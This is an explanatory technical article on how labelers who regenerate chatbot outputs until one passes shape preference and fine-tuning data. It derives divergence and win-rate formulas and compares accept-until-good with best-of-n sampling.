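# Selection effects when annotators resample outputs until one looks good

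## How labelers resample and what data they leave behind

Chatbot developers pay people, called labelers, annotators or crowdworkers, to send prompts to a model and judge its responses. The developers then train later models on these judgments. A language model usually writes something different each time it receives the same prompt, so a labeler who dislikes one response can resample, or ask for another. A labeler who resamples until a response looks acceptable leaves behind a response that differs from what the model usually writes. Statisticians call this difference a selection effect. It can improve the training data, but it can also give a false picture of the model or favor responses that only look good.

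In a hypothetical session, a labeler asks a chat model to explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue. Response A uses the term "Rayleigh scattering" without explaining it. Response B repeats the myth that the sky reflects the sea. Response C is correct but six paragraphs long. Response D is short, correct and readable, so the labeler accepts it and goes on to the next prompt. The training set gains a good explanation, but whether it also records that the model failed three times first depends on the software.

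### From samples to a trained model

Given a prompt, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the response is complete. This procedure defines a probability distribution over responses. If a labeler presses "regenerate" and the model starts again from the prompt alone, the new response is a fresh sample from that distribution. If the rejected response stays in the conversation, or the labeler adds a complaint, the next response comes from a different distribution.

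One way developers can use response D is supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's parameters to make desired responses to given prompts more probable. When the desired responses are the model's own outputs, filtered by a labeler, a test suite or another model, this is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Either way, the training step uses only D, not A, B or C.

The alternative is to train on comparisons. A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt and a label saying which is preferred. From many such pairs developers can train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a score. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that someone prefers response a to response b is

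P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_a − s_b)),

where s_a and s_b are the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices that people actually made become as probable as possible. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding ten points to every response changes nothing. A reward model that has learned from pairs therefore has no pass mark of its own, whereas a labeler who decides that D is "good enough" is applying one. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on learning from human feedback, makes a related point: the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternatives on the screen.

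Once developers have a reward model, they can train the language model to earn high scores from it. They normally add a penalty for straying too far from the starting model, measured by KL divergence. For a new distribution p and an old distribution q, this is the average of log(p/q) over responses drawn from p. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. A coin that always lands heads has a divergence of log 2, about 0.69, from a fair coin. The training objective is the expected reward minus β times the divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

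Direct preference optimization (DPO) optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model. It scores each response as β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the starting model, then puts the difference between two responses' scores into the Bradley–Terry formula. Training on a pair widens the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. DPO needs both responses, so a team that has stored only D cannot use it without first obtaining rejected responses.

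### When the labeler stops

The labeler in the session above followed a rule this report calls accept-until-good, which means drawing responses one at a time and stopping at the first acceptable one. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) analyzes the same rule under the name "rewind-and-repeat" and writes M for the number of draws it takes. The quality standard stays fixed while the number of draws varies, so an easy prompt may need one draw and a hard prompt fifty.

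In best-of-n sampling, someone instead fixes n in advance, the model produces n responses, and the judge keeps the one it ranks highest. The amount of sampling is known beforehand, but the winner isn't guaranteed to be good, since all n responses may be bad. The judge is often a reward model, because few people will read, say, sixteen responses to every prompt.

Under the winner-stays rule, the labeler picks one of two responses, and a new response replaces the loser. If the labeler's taste is consistent and there are no ties, the response left after r choices is the best of the r + 1 seen so far. This is the same result as best-of-n with n = r + 1, except that the labeler chooses n while looking at the results. The comparisons also become more lopsided as the run goes on, because a new response wins the r-th choice only if it beats every earlier one. For exchangeable draws, this happens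 with probability 1/(r + 1), which is 1/2 at the first choice and 1/10 at the ninth.

### What the software stores

A database could keep only the prompt and the accepted response, D, from the session about the sky. That is enough for supervised fine-tuning, but the record would look identical to one where the model succeeded on the first attempt.

It could keep the accepted response together with the rejected ones. A developer can turn this into three preference pairs, D over A, D over B and D over C, although the labeler may never have seen D beside A and nobody has compared A with B. The pairs are inferences from verdicts passed one at a time. (What they reveal about preference is a harder matter than it looks.)

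It could keep only the last pair shown, D over C. That pair is a real side-by-side comparison under winner-stays, but under accept-until-good, C is in the pair only because it came just before the accepted output.

Alternatively, the dataset could record the number of draws, here M = 4, with or without the texts. This number can be recovered from a complete log of rejected responses, but storing it alone takes almost no space and still gives information about how often the model succeeds. None of these records covers a labeler who gives up after thirty tries, unless the software also logs abandoned prompts.

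### Documented collections

For text, the nearest published match to the session above comes from an entertainment app rather than paid labeling. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the Chai Research platform, where people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters and can regenerate any reply they do not like. The researchers labeled regenerated replies as bad and all others as good, then trained a reward model to predict the label. They also tried two other automatic labels, one based on whether the conversation continued and one based on star ratings. Their dataset holds 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a chatbot reply, with a yes-or-no field for whether the user asked for a regeneration. The field does not show how many attempts a reply took.

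Regenerating a response does not always mean the user disliked the previous one, because sometimes the user never saw it. In a post on OpenAI's community forum titled *Extend*, a ChatGPT user complains of regularly regenerating because of server errors and then being asked "Was this response better or worse?" with no earlier response to compare. Another post, *Reinforcement learning by feedback improvement suggestion*, reports the same question after network failures and adds that "better" could refer to speed as well as content. These are anecdotes, and they do not establish how OpenAI uses the answers. According to a reply in the thread *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?*, a newer "Try again" button replaces the old response instead of keeping both versions visible. The reply suggests typing "regenerate" as a new message to keep the original in view, but that puts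 the first answer into the conversation, so the second is no longer a fresh draw from the same distribution.

The record is better for images. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) describes a web application that uses the winner-stays rule. A user writes a caption, receives two generated images and either picks one or declares a tie. After a pick, a new image replaces the rejected one, and this continues until the user changes the prompt. When the paper appeared, the application had gathered 968,965 rankings from 66,798 prompts and 6,394 users, an average of between fourteen and fifteen rankings per prompt. The number per prompt probably varies widely, since some users will have stopped after one choice. To keep a few long runs from dominating training, Kirstain and colleagues gave each example a weight inversely proportional to how often its prompt occurred. They trained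 their scoring model, PickScore, on a filtered subset of 583,747 examples with a two-way version of the Bradley–Terry formula, counting a tie as half a win for each image.

The images in Pick-a-Pic came from several generators, with varying settings for how closely each image should follow the prompt. This departs from the textbook rule and matters for any claim about "the model". A user who kept rejecting images was sampling from a mixture, and an image could lose because it came from a weaker generator.

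*JourneyDB* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2023) collected images from the public chat channel of Midjourney, a commercial image generator. Users there post a prompt, receive several images and select the one they prefer for upscaling to a higher resolution. According to *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024), Midjourney produces four images, the user upscales one, and only upscaled images enter the dataset. The dataset therefore holds the results of best-of-4 selection by a human judge, without the three rejected images. Ferbach and colleagues model the user's choice with the Bradley–Terry formula, extended to several options. The user picks each image with a probability proportional to e raised to its score, and so often picks a slightly worse image over a slightly better one.

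The dataset contains 4,692,751 images but only 1,730,639 distinct prompts, or about 2.7 images per prompt. These counts don't show why prompts repeat. Some users may have upscaled two images from one set of four. Others may have rerun a prompt after a disappointing first set, which would be resampling on top of best-of-4. Different users may also have entered the same popular prompt.

OpenAI's FeedME method also keeps only the top-rated outputs, in this case text. Labelers rated model outputs on a seven-point scale, and OpenAI fine-tuned on those that received a 7. This threshold works like the labeler's pass mark in accept-until-good, but it doesn't require anyone to resample. If no output for a prompt earns a 7, that prompt drops out of the training data, whereas a patient labeler who resamples would eventually have supplied an example for it. The same pass mark can therefore produce datasets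 with different mixes of prompts.

In the data that Anthropic collected for its early assistant, some of the selection happened before any human saw a response. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers held conversations in which each turn offered two responses. In the helpfulness task, the worker chose the better response and the conversation continued from there. In the red-teaming task, meant to expose bad behavior, the worker chose the more harmful one. The base portion of the data, 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons, used ordinary samples. A further 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 red-teaming comparisons came from "rejection-sampling" models. For these, the system drew k responses, most often 16, scored them with a reward model trained on the base portion, and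 showed the worker the one with the highest score. The workers had no regenerate button, so the system did all the resampling. They did notice that the responses took longer to arrive, and Anthropic raised their pay to compensate.

Bai and colleagues then applied a second filter. They left out every comparison in which the worker expressed only the weakest available preference, so near-ties are missing from the data. To avoid cherry-picking the sample dialogues in their paper, they generated 17 responses per prompt and printed the one with the median reward-model score.

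The ratio of rejected to accepted responses in a dataset is weak evidence of how anyone collected it. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,386 preference pairs over 2,243 prompts on Islamic ethics, law and theology, with a mean of 1.05 accepted and 2.32 rejected responses per prompt. Resampling a fairly capable model until one response was good would produce a similar ratio, but nobody resampled here. Experts saw responses from three different models side by side and marked each as great, acceptable or unacceptable, so the two or three rejections per prompt reflect the number of models shown. When the responses fell short, the experts usually wrote a better one or edited an existing one, and in 91% of the pairs the accepted response is an expert's work. The selection in this dataset was of prompts, because the experts kept only those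 on which at least one model had failed.

### What labeling guidelines allow

Published instructions for paid labelers seldom mention regeneration. The clearest exception is the manual for a commercial annotation tool, Labelbox's *Live multimodal chat evaluation*. Annotators using the tool can generate additional responses to each prompt or write their own, and can reset a prompt and its outputs after a mistake or when something blocks them. They could use either feature to resample until an output looks good, but the manual contains no instruction to do this and no figures on how often it happens.

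Other documents describe a fixed set of responses. Under Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, a template from a company that supplies labelers, the worker writes a prompt, ranks the outputs and explains the ranking. Documentation from Scale AI, another supplier, describes a record with a prompt, several model responses, preference annotations, a written justification and sometimes a rewrite of the preferred response. The listed contents do not include the number of draws.

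Labelers who work from a fixed set of responses still encounter prompts for which every response is bad, and developers handle these cases differently. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which documents a public dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, removes a sample if even one annotator marks neither response as valid. The *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (2024), from a Chinese developer, requires annotators to modify the best response if it falls below the standard. For Meta's Llama 3, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators either edited the chosen response or prompted the model with feedback to revise it. In part of that data, an edited response ranks above the chosen one, which ranks above the rejected one. Revision with feedback resembles resampling because the labeler gets a new attempt, but that attempt depends on the feedback, so the mathematics of independent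 draws does not apply.

How common free resampling is among paid labelers is unknown. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process and notes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He adds that little research has examined how small interface changes affect labelers' behavior. A regenerate button is one such change. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found that the report on Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, describes screening tests for the people who wrote fine-tuning examples but does not specify whether the people who compared responses took the same tests. It also found that the report does not give their number or demographics. Developers who do not report how many labelers they hired are unlikely to report how often each one resampled. Most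 evidence on the effects of resampling has to come from related cases: reward models that pick among samples, people who choose images, and simulations.

### A running example

To compare those effects more easily, suppose that each response's quality is a single number, and that over repeated draws for a prompt it follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Zero is the quality of the model's average response, and the unit is arbitrary. The labeler accepts any response whose quality exceeds 1.28. One response in ten does, so the acceptance rate, written w, is 0.1.

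If draws are independent, a session takes ten draws on average. About 7% of sessions end on exactly the fourth draw, as the session about the sky did, and about 34% end by the fourth. Roughly one in eight needs more than twenty. A best-of-10 rule also uses ten draws, but 35% of the time none of the ten is good enough for this labeler, and the rule returns a response that the labeler would have refused.

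The example deliberately idealizes the labeler, who judges quality without error, never tires and keeps the threshold at 1.28 through the fortieth draw. It also uses the same acceptance rate for every prompt, though real prompts differ enormously in difficulty. Relaxing any of these assumptions changes the results.

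## The distribution of responses that pass

If the threshold stays fixed and the labeler judges consistently, a short calculation gives the exact distribution of accepted responses. Write π(y) for the probability that the model answers a given prompt with response y, and suppose that y is good enough to pass. The session ends with y on the first draw with probability π(y). It ends with y on the second draw if the first response fails, which has probability 1 − w, and the model then writes y, so this has probability (1 − w)π(y). Ending with y on the k-th draw has probability (1 − w)^(k−1) π(y). These terms form a geometric series that sums to π(y)/w. The probability that a session ends with y is therefore

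π(y)/w if y passes, and 0 if y fails.

The responses that pass follow a truncated distribution, which is the model's own distribution with everything below the threshold removed. Their original probabilities sum to w, so dividing each by w makes them sum to one. In the running example, w = 0.1, so every passing response becomes ten times as likely as before. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* gives the same formula. If the judge makes mistakes, the cutoff applies to the judge's score rather than to true quality.

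The rule is a special case of classical rejection sampling, a way to draw from a target distribution when one can only draw from another. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes the general procedure. The sampler draws y, computes the ratio of its target probability to its original probability, and accepts y with probability equal to that ratio divided by a constant no smaller than the largest ratio. For the truncated target, the ratio is 1/w above the threshold and 0 below it. With 1/w as the constant, the sampler accepts every passing response and rejects all others, as the labeler does.

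The formula doesn't include the number of draws, so for one prompt and one threshold, a response accepted on the fortieth draw is on average as good as one accepted on the first. This doesn't hold for a dataset that pools many prompts, because long sessions usually come from hard prompts.

Truncation also leaves the relative odds among passing responses unchanged. In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) study the same rule with an automatic check in place of the labeler, such as whether a text contains a required string. Suppose the model is 100 times more likely to write that farmers first grew potatoes in South America than in Africa. If both sentences pass the check, the first is still 100 times more likely after selection. A labeler who checks only for readability therefore does not change the ratio of true to false claims among readable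 responses.

Kim and colleagues also prove that, of all distributions containing only passing responses, the truncated one has the smallest KL divergence from the model. For any such distribution p, the divergence from the model equals the divergence of p from the truncated distribution plus log(1/w). The first term is never negative, so the divergence from the model is at least log(1/w). A labeler who resamples until a particular response comes up therefore produces a distribution further from the model than a labeler who takes the first passing response.

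Fine-tuning on accepted responses moves a model toward the truncated distribution but doesn't generally reach it. Standard fine-tuning never lowers a token's probability to exactly zero, so the trained model can still write responses that the labeler would reject. Assuming the standard conjecture that P ≠ NP, Kim and colleagues prove that for some models and some easily checked standards, no efficiently computable model that writes one token at a time has exactly the truncated distribution.

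### Draws, divergence and win rate

Each draw passes with probability w, so a session takes 1/w draws on average, or ten in the running example. Every accepted response is 1/w times as likely as it was before selection. The log of this ratio is the same for all of them, so its average, the KL divergence, is log(1/w), or 2.30 for w = 0.1. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the more general result that taking the first sample that falls in a chosen subset produces a KL divergence equal to the negative log of the subset's probability.

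The win rate is the probability that an accepted response beats a fresh one from the same model to the same prompt, with ties counting as half a win. With probability 1 − w, the fresh response falls below the threshold and the accepted response wins. With probability w, the fresh response also passes. Both responses then come from the same truncated distribution, so the accepted response has a win rate of 1/2. The overall win rate is therefore (1 − w) + w/2 = 1 − w/2, which is 0.95 for w = 0.1.

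None of these results depends on the shape of the quality distribution. If labelers accept one response in ten, a model that writes mostly excellent responses has the same divergence and win rate as a model that writes mostly poor ones. The average quality of the accepted responses does depend on the shape. For the bell curve in the running example, standard formulas for a truncated normal distribution give accepted responses a mean quality of 1.75 and a variance of 0.17, compared with 0 and 1 for fresh responses. Accepted responses are much better than fresh ones, and they are much more alike in quality because most score only slightly above the threshold of 1.28.

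Each halving of the acceptance rate doubles the expected number of draws, adds log 2 (about 0.69) to the divergence, and halves the chance that a fresh response is better than the accepted one. Mean quality rises by less with each halving. When a labeler goes from accepting one response in ten to one in a hundred, the average number of draws rises from 10 to 100, while mean quality rises from 1.75 to 2.67.

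### Estimating the divergence from draw counts

A developer who has only the accepted responses cannot compute log(1/w), because w is unknown. The number of draws M provides an estimate. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* proves that the harmonic number

H_(M−1) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(M − 1), with H_0 = 0,

has an expected value of exactly log(1/w). The paper's proof uses a known series for harmonic numbers, but there is a shorter route. The term 1/j enters the sum only if the first j draws all fail, which has probability (1 − w)^j. The expected value is therefore (1 − w) + (1 − w)²/2 + (1 − w)³/3 and so on, which is the standard series for log(1/w).

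The session about the sky took four draws, so its estimate is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or 1.83. A session that succeeds on the first draw gives an estimate of zero, and one that takes ten draws gives 2.83. The more obvious estimate, log M, is too low on average. When w = 0.1, its expected value is about 1.86, while the true divergence is 2.30.

The same estimator, with its sign reversed, is useful in cognitive science. In *Unbiased and efficient log-likelihood estimation with inverse binomial sampling*, van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020) explain that a researcher can run a simulation until its output matches what a participant did, then use the number of runs to estimate how probable the model makes that behavior. They show that no other unbiased estimator based on this stopping rule has a lower variance, and that this estimator's variance never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64, however small the probability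 is.

That bound still allows a lot of noise in a single session. For w = 0.1, their variance formula gives a standard deviation of 1.14, about half the quantity itself, so one draw count is weak evidence about one prompt. Averaging over a hundred sessions with the same acceptance rate reduces the standard deviation to 0.11.

Averaging the harmonic numbers also works when the acceptance rate differs between prompts, because each session's estimate is unbiased for its own prompt. Suppose half the prompts have an acceptance rate of 0.5 and the other half 0.01. The average divergence is 2.65, and the average of the harmonic numbers will approach that figure. Averaging the draw counts instead would give about 51, whose log is 3.93, because the prompts with the low rate account for most of the draws.

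If the number of draws is fixed instead, any estimate of log(1/w) from the pass-or-fail marks will be biased, whatever the formula. Van Opheusden and colleagues compare the problem to that of a gambler who has lost a hundred bets in a row on a slot machine. The gambler can infer that the win rate is probably below 1%, but not whether it is 0.1% or 0.01%, which are far apart on a log scale. In the running example, a developer is in the same position after the 35% of best-of-10 sessions that produce no passing response.

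The estimate from M requires fresh draws, a steady threshold and a record of every session. If the software discards abandoned prompts, the longest runs are lost and the estimate is too low. When all three conditions hold, storing one integer per prompt is enough to measure how strong the selection was across a dataset, but not to undo it without other information.

### The distribution under best-of-n

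For best-of-n, let F(y) be the probability that a fresh response is no better than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it is strictly worse. Assume that no two different responses have the same quality. All n responses are no better than y with probability F(y)^n, and all are strictly worse with probability F⁻(y)^n. The best response is y in the first case but not the second, so best-of-n returns y with probability

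F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n.

When the model has many possible responses and each is rare, the probability that best-of-n returns y is close to n F(y)^(n−1) π(y). *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) uses this form. Best-of-n therefore multiplies each response's original probability by a weight that rises smoothly with its rank. For n = 10, the weight is about 0.02 for a response of median quality, 3.9 at the 90th percentile and 10 at the top. Responses above roughly the 77th percentile become more common and the rest become rarer. Accept-until-good with w = 0.1 has a weight of 0 up to the 90th percentile and 10 above it.

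The divergence and win rate can be derived from percentiles. If there are no ties, a fresh response's percentile u, written as a number between 0 and 1, is uniformly distributed whatever the distribution of quality. The percentile of the best of n responses then has density n u^(n−1). *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) gives this density in an example. The KL divergence is the average of log(n u^(n−1)) under that density. Since the average of log u is −1/n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.40 for n = 10.

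By the same symmetry as under winner-stays, a fresh response beats the best of n others with probability 1/(n + 1). Best-of-n therefore has a win rate of n/(n + 1), or 0.909 for n = 10.

### Why the divergence formula is only a bound

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* proves that log n − (n − 1)/n is an upper bound on the divergence for language models, and uses a model with only two possible outputs to show how the two can differ. Researchers had long treated the formula as exact. OpenAI's post gave it on the condition that no single outcome has positive probability, which language models don't meet because they give positive probability to every response they can write.

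Suppose the only two possible outputs are a good answer and a bad one, each with probability 1/2. Best-of-n returns the bad answer only if all n draws are bad, which has probability 1/2^n. With n = 10 that is one in 1,024, and the true divergence is 0.685, less than half of the 1.40 that the formula gives. At n = 1,000 the formula gives 5.91, but the true divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.693, because the good answer started with probability 1/2 and cannot become more than twice as likely. The formula is too high because it counts choosing among identical good answers as further selection, even though that choice doesn't change the output.

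The win rate in this example also approaches 0.75 instead of 1, because half of all fresh responses are good and tie with the selected one. In general, n/(n + 1) is also an upper bound on the win rate. Accept-until-good, with a threshold that admits only the good answer, has w = 0.5, a divergence of log 2 and a win rate of 0.75, the same values that best-of-n approaches.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the bound on divergence in another way. It expresses the rewards as a function of exponential random variables, for which the formula is exact. Applying the same function to two distributions cannot increase the divergence between them. The divergence stays the same if the function is one-to-one, but it can fall if the function maps many values to a single response, as in the two-outcome example.

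For long, open-ended responses, the difference between the formula and the true divergence hardly matters. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula exceeds the true divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is less than 0.0002 when n = 10 and δ is one in a million. The gap becomes large when n times the probability of the best response is well above one. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* shows this with a Gemma model and automatic scores. On prompts with little room for variation, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at n of about 20. Studies that plotted win rate against the formula therefore overstated how far best-of-n had moved from the model, which made it look slightly worse than it is.

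### The two rules compared

The table applies both rules to the running example, using the formulas above and standard results for the normal distribution. The number of draws is an average for accept-until-good and exact for best-of-n.

| Rule | Draws | KL divergence | Win rate | Mean quality | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept-until-good, w = 1/10 | 10 | 2.30 | 0.950 | 1.75 | 0.17 |
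| Best-of-10 | 10 | 1.40 | 0.909 | 1.54 | 0.34 |
| Best-of-26 | 26 | 2.30 | 0.963 | 1.98 | 0.26 |
| Accept-until-good, w = 1/26 | 26 | 3.26 | 0.981 | 2.17 | 0.13 |

With ten draws each, accept-until-good produces better responses on average than best-of-n, but its output distribution diverges further from the model's. At the same divergence of 2.30, best-of-n has a higher win rate and mean quality, but it needs 26 draws instead of ten. About 6% of best-of-26 sessions still contain no response that this labeler would accept.

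The pattern holds beyond this example when selection is strong and ties are rare. The formulas imply that, with the same average number of draws, accept-until-good loses to a fresh response about half as often as best-of-n but has nearly one more unit of divergence. To reach the same divergence, best-of-n needs about 2.7 times as many draws, and it then loses about 26% less often than accept-until-good.

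*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* reaches the same conclusion. It plots both rules for a toy model with three possible responses and for a model with many rare ones, and best-of-n has the better trade-off between win rate and divergence in both. The paper also finds that accept-until-good raises reward more for a given compute budget. This is because accept-until-good stops as soon as it succeeds, which leaves more draws for the sessions that need them. Its trade-off is worse because it treats a response that barely passes the same as a superb one, so all of its divergence comes from excluding responses below the threshold and none from favoring the best responses above it.

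Best-of-n achieves nearly the highest win rate possible at a given level of divergence. Gui and colleagues derive this maximum, assuming no ties. At a divergence of 2.30, their formula gives a win rate of 0.9632, and best-of-n matches it to four decimal places if n can be fractional (about 26.2).

Best-of-n is not as close to optimal on average reward. Balasundaram and Rameshwar show that, for continuous rewards, it exactly matches the reward-maximizing distribution only when the rewards follow an exponential curve that rises to a ceiling. In the running example, quality follows a bell curve instead. The highest mean quality possible at a divergence of 2.30 is 2.15, which comes from shifting the bell curve upward, while best-of-26 reaches 1.98. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives a starker example with three responses whose probabilities are 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and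 whose rewards are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-n stays clearly below the best achievable reward for its divergence until n reaches about 50.

The better rule depends on what the divergence is supposed to measure. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* treats a small divergence as a sign that the model keeps its other abilities, which matters if the selected responses go to users or into training. For someone using the stored responses to study the model, the divergence measures how unrepresentative they are. If labelers' time is scarce, the number of draws matters more than the divergence.

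A fixed threshold is the best possible stopping rule when each draw takes effort. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) connects resampling to the "Pandora's Box" problem in economics, in which someone pays to open boxes with random prizes and may keep the best one. If the boxes are all alike and the distribution of prizes is known, the optimal policy is to stop at the first prize above a threshold. The threshold is set so that the expected amount by which the next prize exceeds it, counting shortfalls as zero, equals the price of opening a box. In the running example, stopping at 1.28 is optimal for a labeler who would give up about 0.047 units of quality to avoid reading another response.

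Kalayci and colleagues tested an adaptive version of accept-until-good that learns the threshold as it samples, with reward models as judges. It matched the reward of best-of-n with 15–35% fewer responses on average. If quality follows a bell curve and the threshold is known in advance, accept-until-good can match the mean quality of best-of-10 with about 6.5 draws on average, a similar saving of 35%.

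Typical reward scores varied widely from prompt to prompt, so their method sets the benchmark for each prompt at the 99th percentile of the model's own responses to it. A percentile cutoff keeps w, and so the strength of selection, the same for every prompt. A labeler who instead demands the same absolute quality everywhere selects weakly on easy prompts and very strongly on hard ones. With acceptance rates of 0.9 and 0.01, for example, the divergence is 0.11 on the easy prompt and 4.61 on the hard one.

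## The case that selection improves training data

On the hard prompt in that example, the accepted responses diverge from the model's own distribution by 4.61. This is a serious distortion for someone studying how the model behaves, but it is the reason to collect the data for training. A fine-tuning step on an unfiltered sample of the model's own responses would, on average, leave its parameters unchanged, so training data have to differ from the model's usual output to teach it anything. Defenders of selection can add that accept-until-good changes the distribution in the right way, because it removes the responses the labeler rejects and alters nothing else.

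### The smallest change that excludes rejected responses

The claim that nothing else changes rests on a result from Kim and colleagues: of all distributions containing only passing responses, the truncated one is closest to the model. Every other such distribution has the same divergence of log(1/w), plus its own divergence from the truncated distribution. Suppose that only two responses pass, and that the model writes one with probability 0.06 and the other with probability 0.04. Accept-until-good returns them 60% and 40% of the time, a divergence of 2.30. A dataset with equal shares of the two would have a divergence of 2.32, and one with only the first would have 2.81. The extra divergence does not help meet the labeler's standard. A person who writes an ideal response from scratch is likely to add much more of it, because the text also reflects that person's vocabulary, opinions and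 preferred length.

The argument depends on measuring divergence from the new distribution to the old one. Divergence from the old distribution to the new one is infinite whenever the new one excludes a response the model can write, so it cannot be used to rank the candidate distributions.

In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) take the truncated distribution as an explicit training target and ask why reinforcement learning so often makes a model's answers less varied. They attribute this to which divergence training minimizes. Fine-tuning on filtered samples from the original model minimizes the divergence of the target from the trained model, which heavily penalizes leaving out any kind of acceptable response. Reinforcement learning minimizes the reverse divergence, which penalizes unacceptable responses but puts little penalty on omissions. The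 researchers used 10,000 problems and several compromises between the two divergences to train a seven-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check each proof. Models trained with compromises closer to the first divergence solved more test problems within 256 attempts, while those trained closer to the second succeeded more often on a single attempt. The baselines did not include rejection-sampling fine-tuning, so the results support the choice of target more than that method.

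Fine-tuning only approximates the truncated distribution, which has an acceptance rate of 100%. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) bounds how far the fine-tuned model's acceptance rate can fall below that. The loss in fine-tuning is the negative log-probability of an accepted response. If the model's average loss exceeds the lowest possible value by Δ, its acceptance rate is at least 1 − √(Δ/2). An excess of 0.02 therefore guarantees an acceptance rate of at least 90%, while an excess of 2 or more guarantees nothing. Staying within 0.02 is difficult, because for a 500-token response it allows an average excess of only 0.00004 per token.

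### The link to reinforcement learning

Resampling can also reach the optimum of the penalized reward objective that developers use in reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) gives a rule that produces this optimum exactly. The rule accepts each response with probability e^((r − r_max)/β), where r is the response's reward, r_max is the highest possible reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the rule accepts every passing response and accepts a failing one with probability e^(−1/β), which is about 1 in 22,000 at β = 0.1. If 10% of the model's responses pass, only about 0.04% of the responses in the optimal distribution would then be failures. Kruszewski and colleagues prove that the optimum becomes the truncated distribution as β shrinks to zero. A labeler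 who presses "regenerate" until a response passes is thus sampling from the distribution that reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward and a small penalty is meant to reach.

There is a second link, at the level of a single training step. Write ∇ for the gradient, the list of rates at which a quantity changes as each of the model's parameters changes. A fine-tuning step on response y moves the parameters in the direction ∇log π(y), which equals ∇π(y)/π(y). Under accept-until-good, a passing response y turns up with probability π(y)/w, so its contribution to the average step is

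(π(y)/w) × (∇π(y)/π(y)) = ∇π(y)/w.

The acceptance rate w is the sum of π(y) over passing responses, so these contributions add up to ∇w/w, the gradient of log w. The first training step on accept-until-good data therefore raises the logarithm of the acceptance rate, averaged over prompts.

If a developer instead draws a fixed number N of responses per prompt and trains on all that pass, each draw produces y with probability π(y), so the division by w disappears and the average step is N∇w. This step raises the average acceptance rate itself. REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning algorithm from 1992, makes the same update when the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Davis and Recht (2025) derive both results in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*.

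Both describe only the first step, when the stored responses are still samples from the current model. After that, REINFORCE draws new responses, whereas fine-tuning continues on the old ones and moves toward the truncated version of the original model. Russo regards reusing the old responses as a practical advantage, because generating and labeling responses often costs far more than extra training steps on existing data.

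### How much weight hard prompts receive

The two objectives weight easy and hard prompts differently. If an easy prompt has an acceptance rate w of 0.5 and a hard one has a rate of 0.01, keeping every passing output from 100 draws on each yields about 50 examples for the easy prompt and one for the hard prompt. Accept-until-good yields one example for each. The first rule gives the gradient ∇w the same weight on both prompts, while accept-until-good gives it a weight of 1/w, which is 2 on the easy prompt and 100 on the hard one.

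A labeler who gives up after N failures falls between these rules. The session produces an example with probability 1 − (1 − w)^N, so the weight becomes (1 − (1 − w)^N)/w. With a limit of thirty tries, the weight on the hard prompt falls from 100 to 26. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same formula in a different way, for a method that always draws N responses and averages the training step over those that pass.

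The table also includes GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common reinforcement-learning method for training models to reason. GRPO draws a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes responses with below-average rewards less probable. GRPO's weight is approximately 1/√(w(1 − w)).

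| Rule | w = 0.01 | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed draws, keep all that pass | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 10.1 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 10.1 |
| Accept-until-good, limit of 16 tries | 14.9 | 8.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Accept-until-good, no limit | 100 | 10 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

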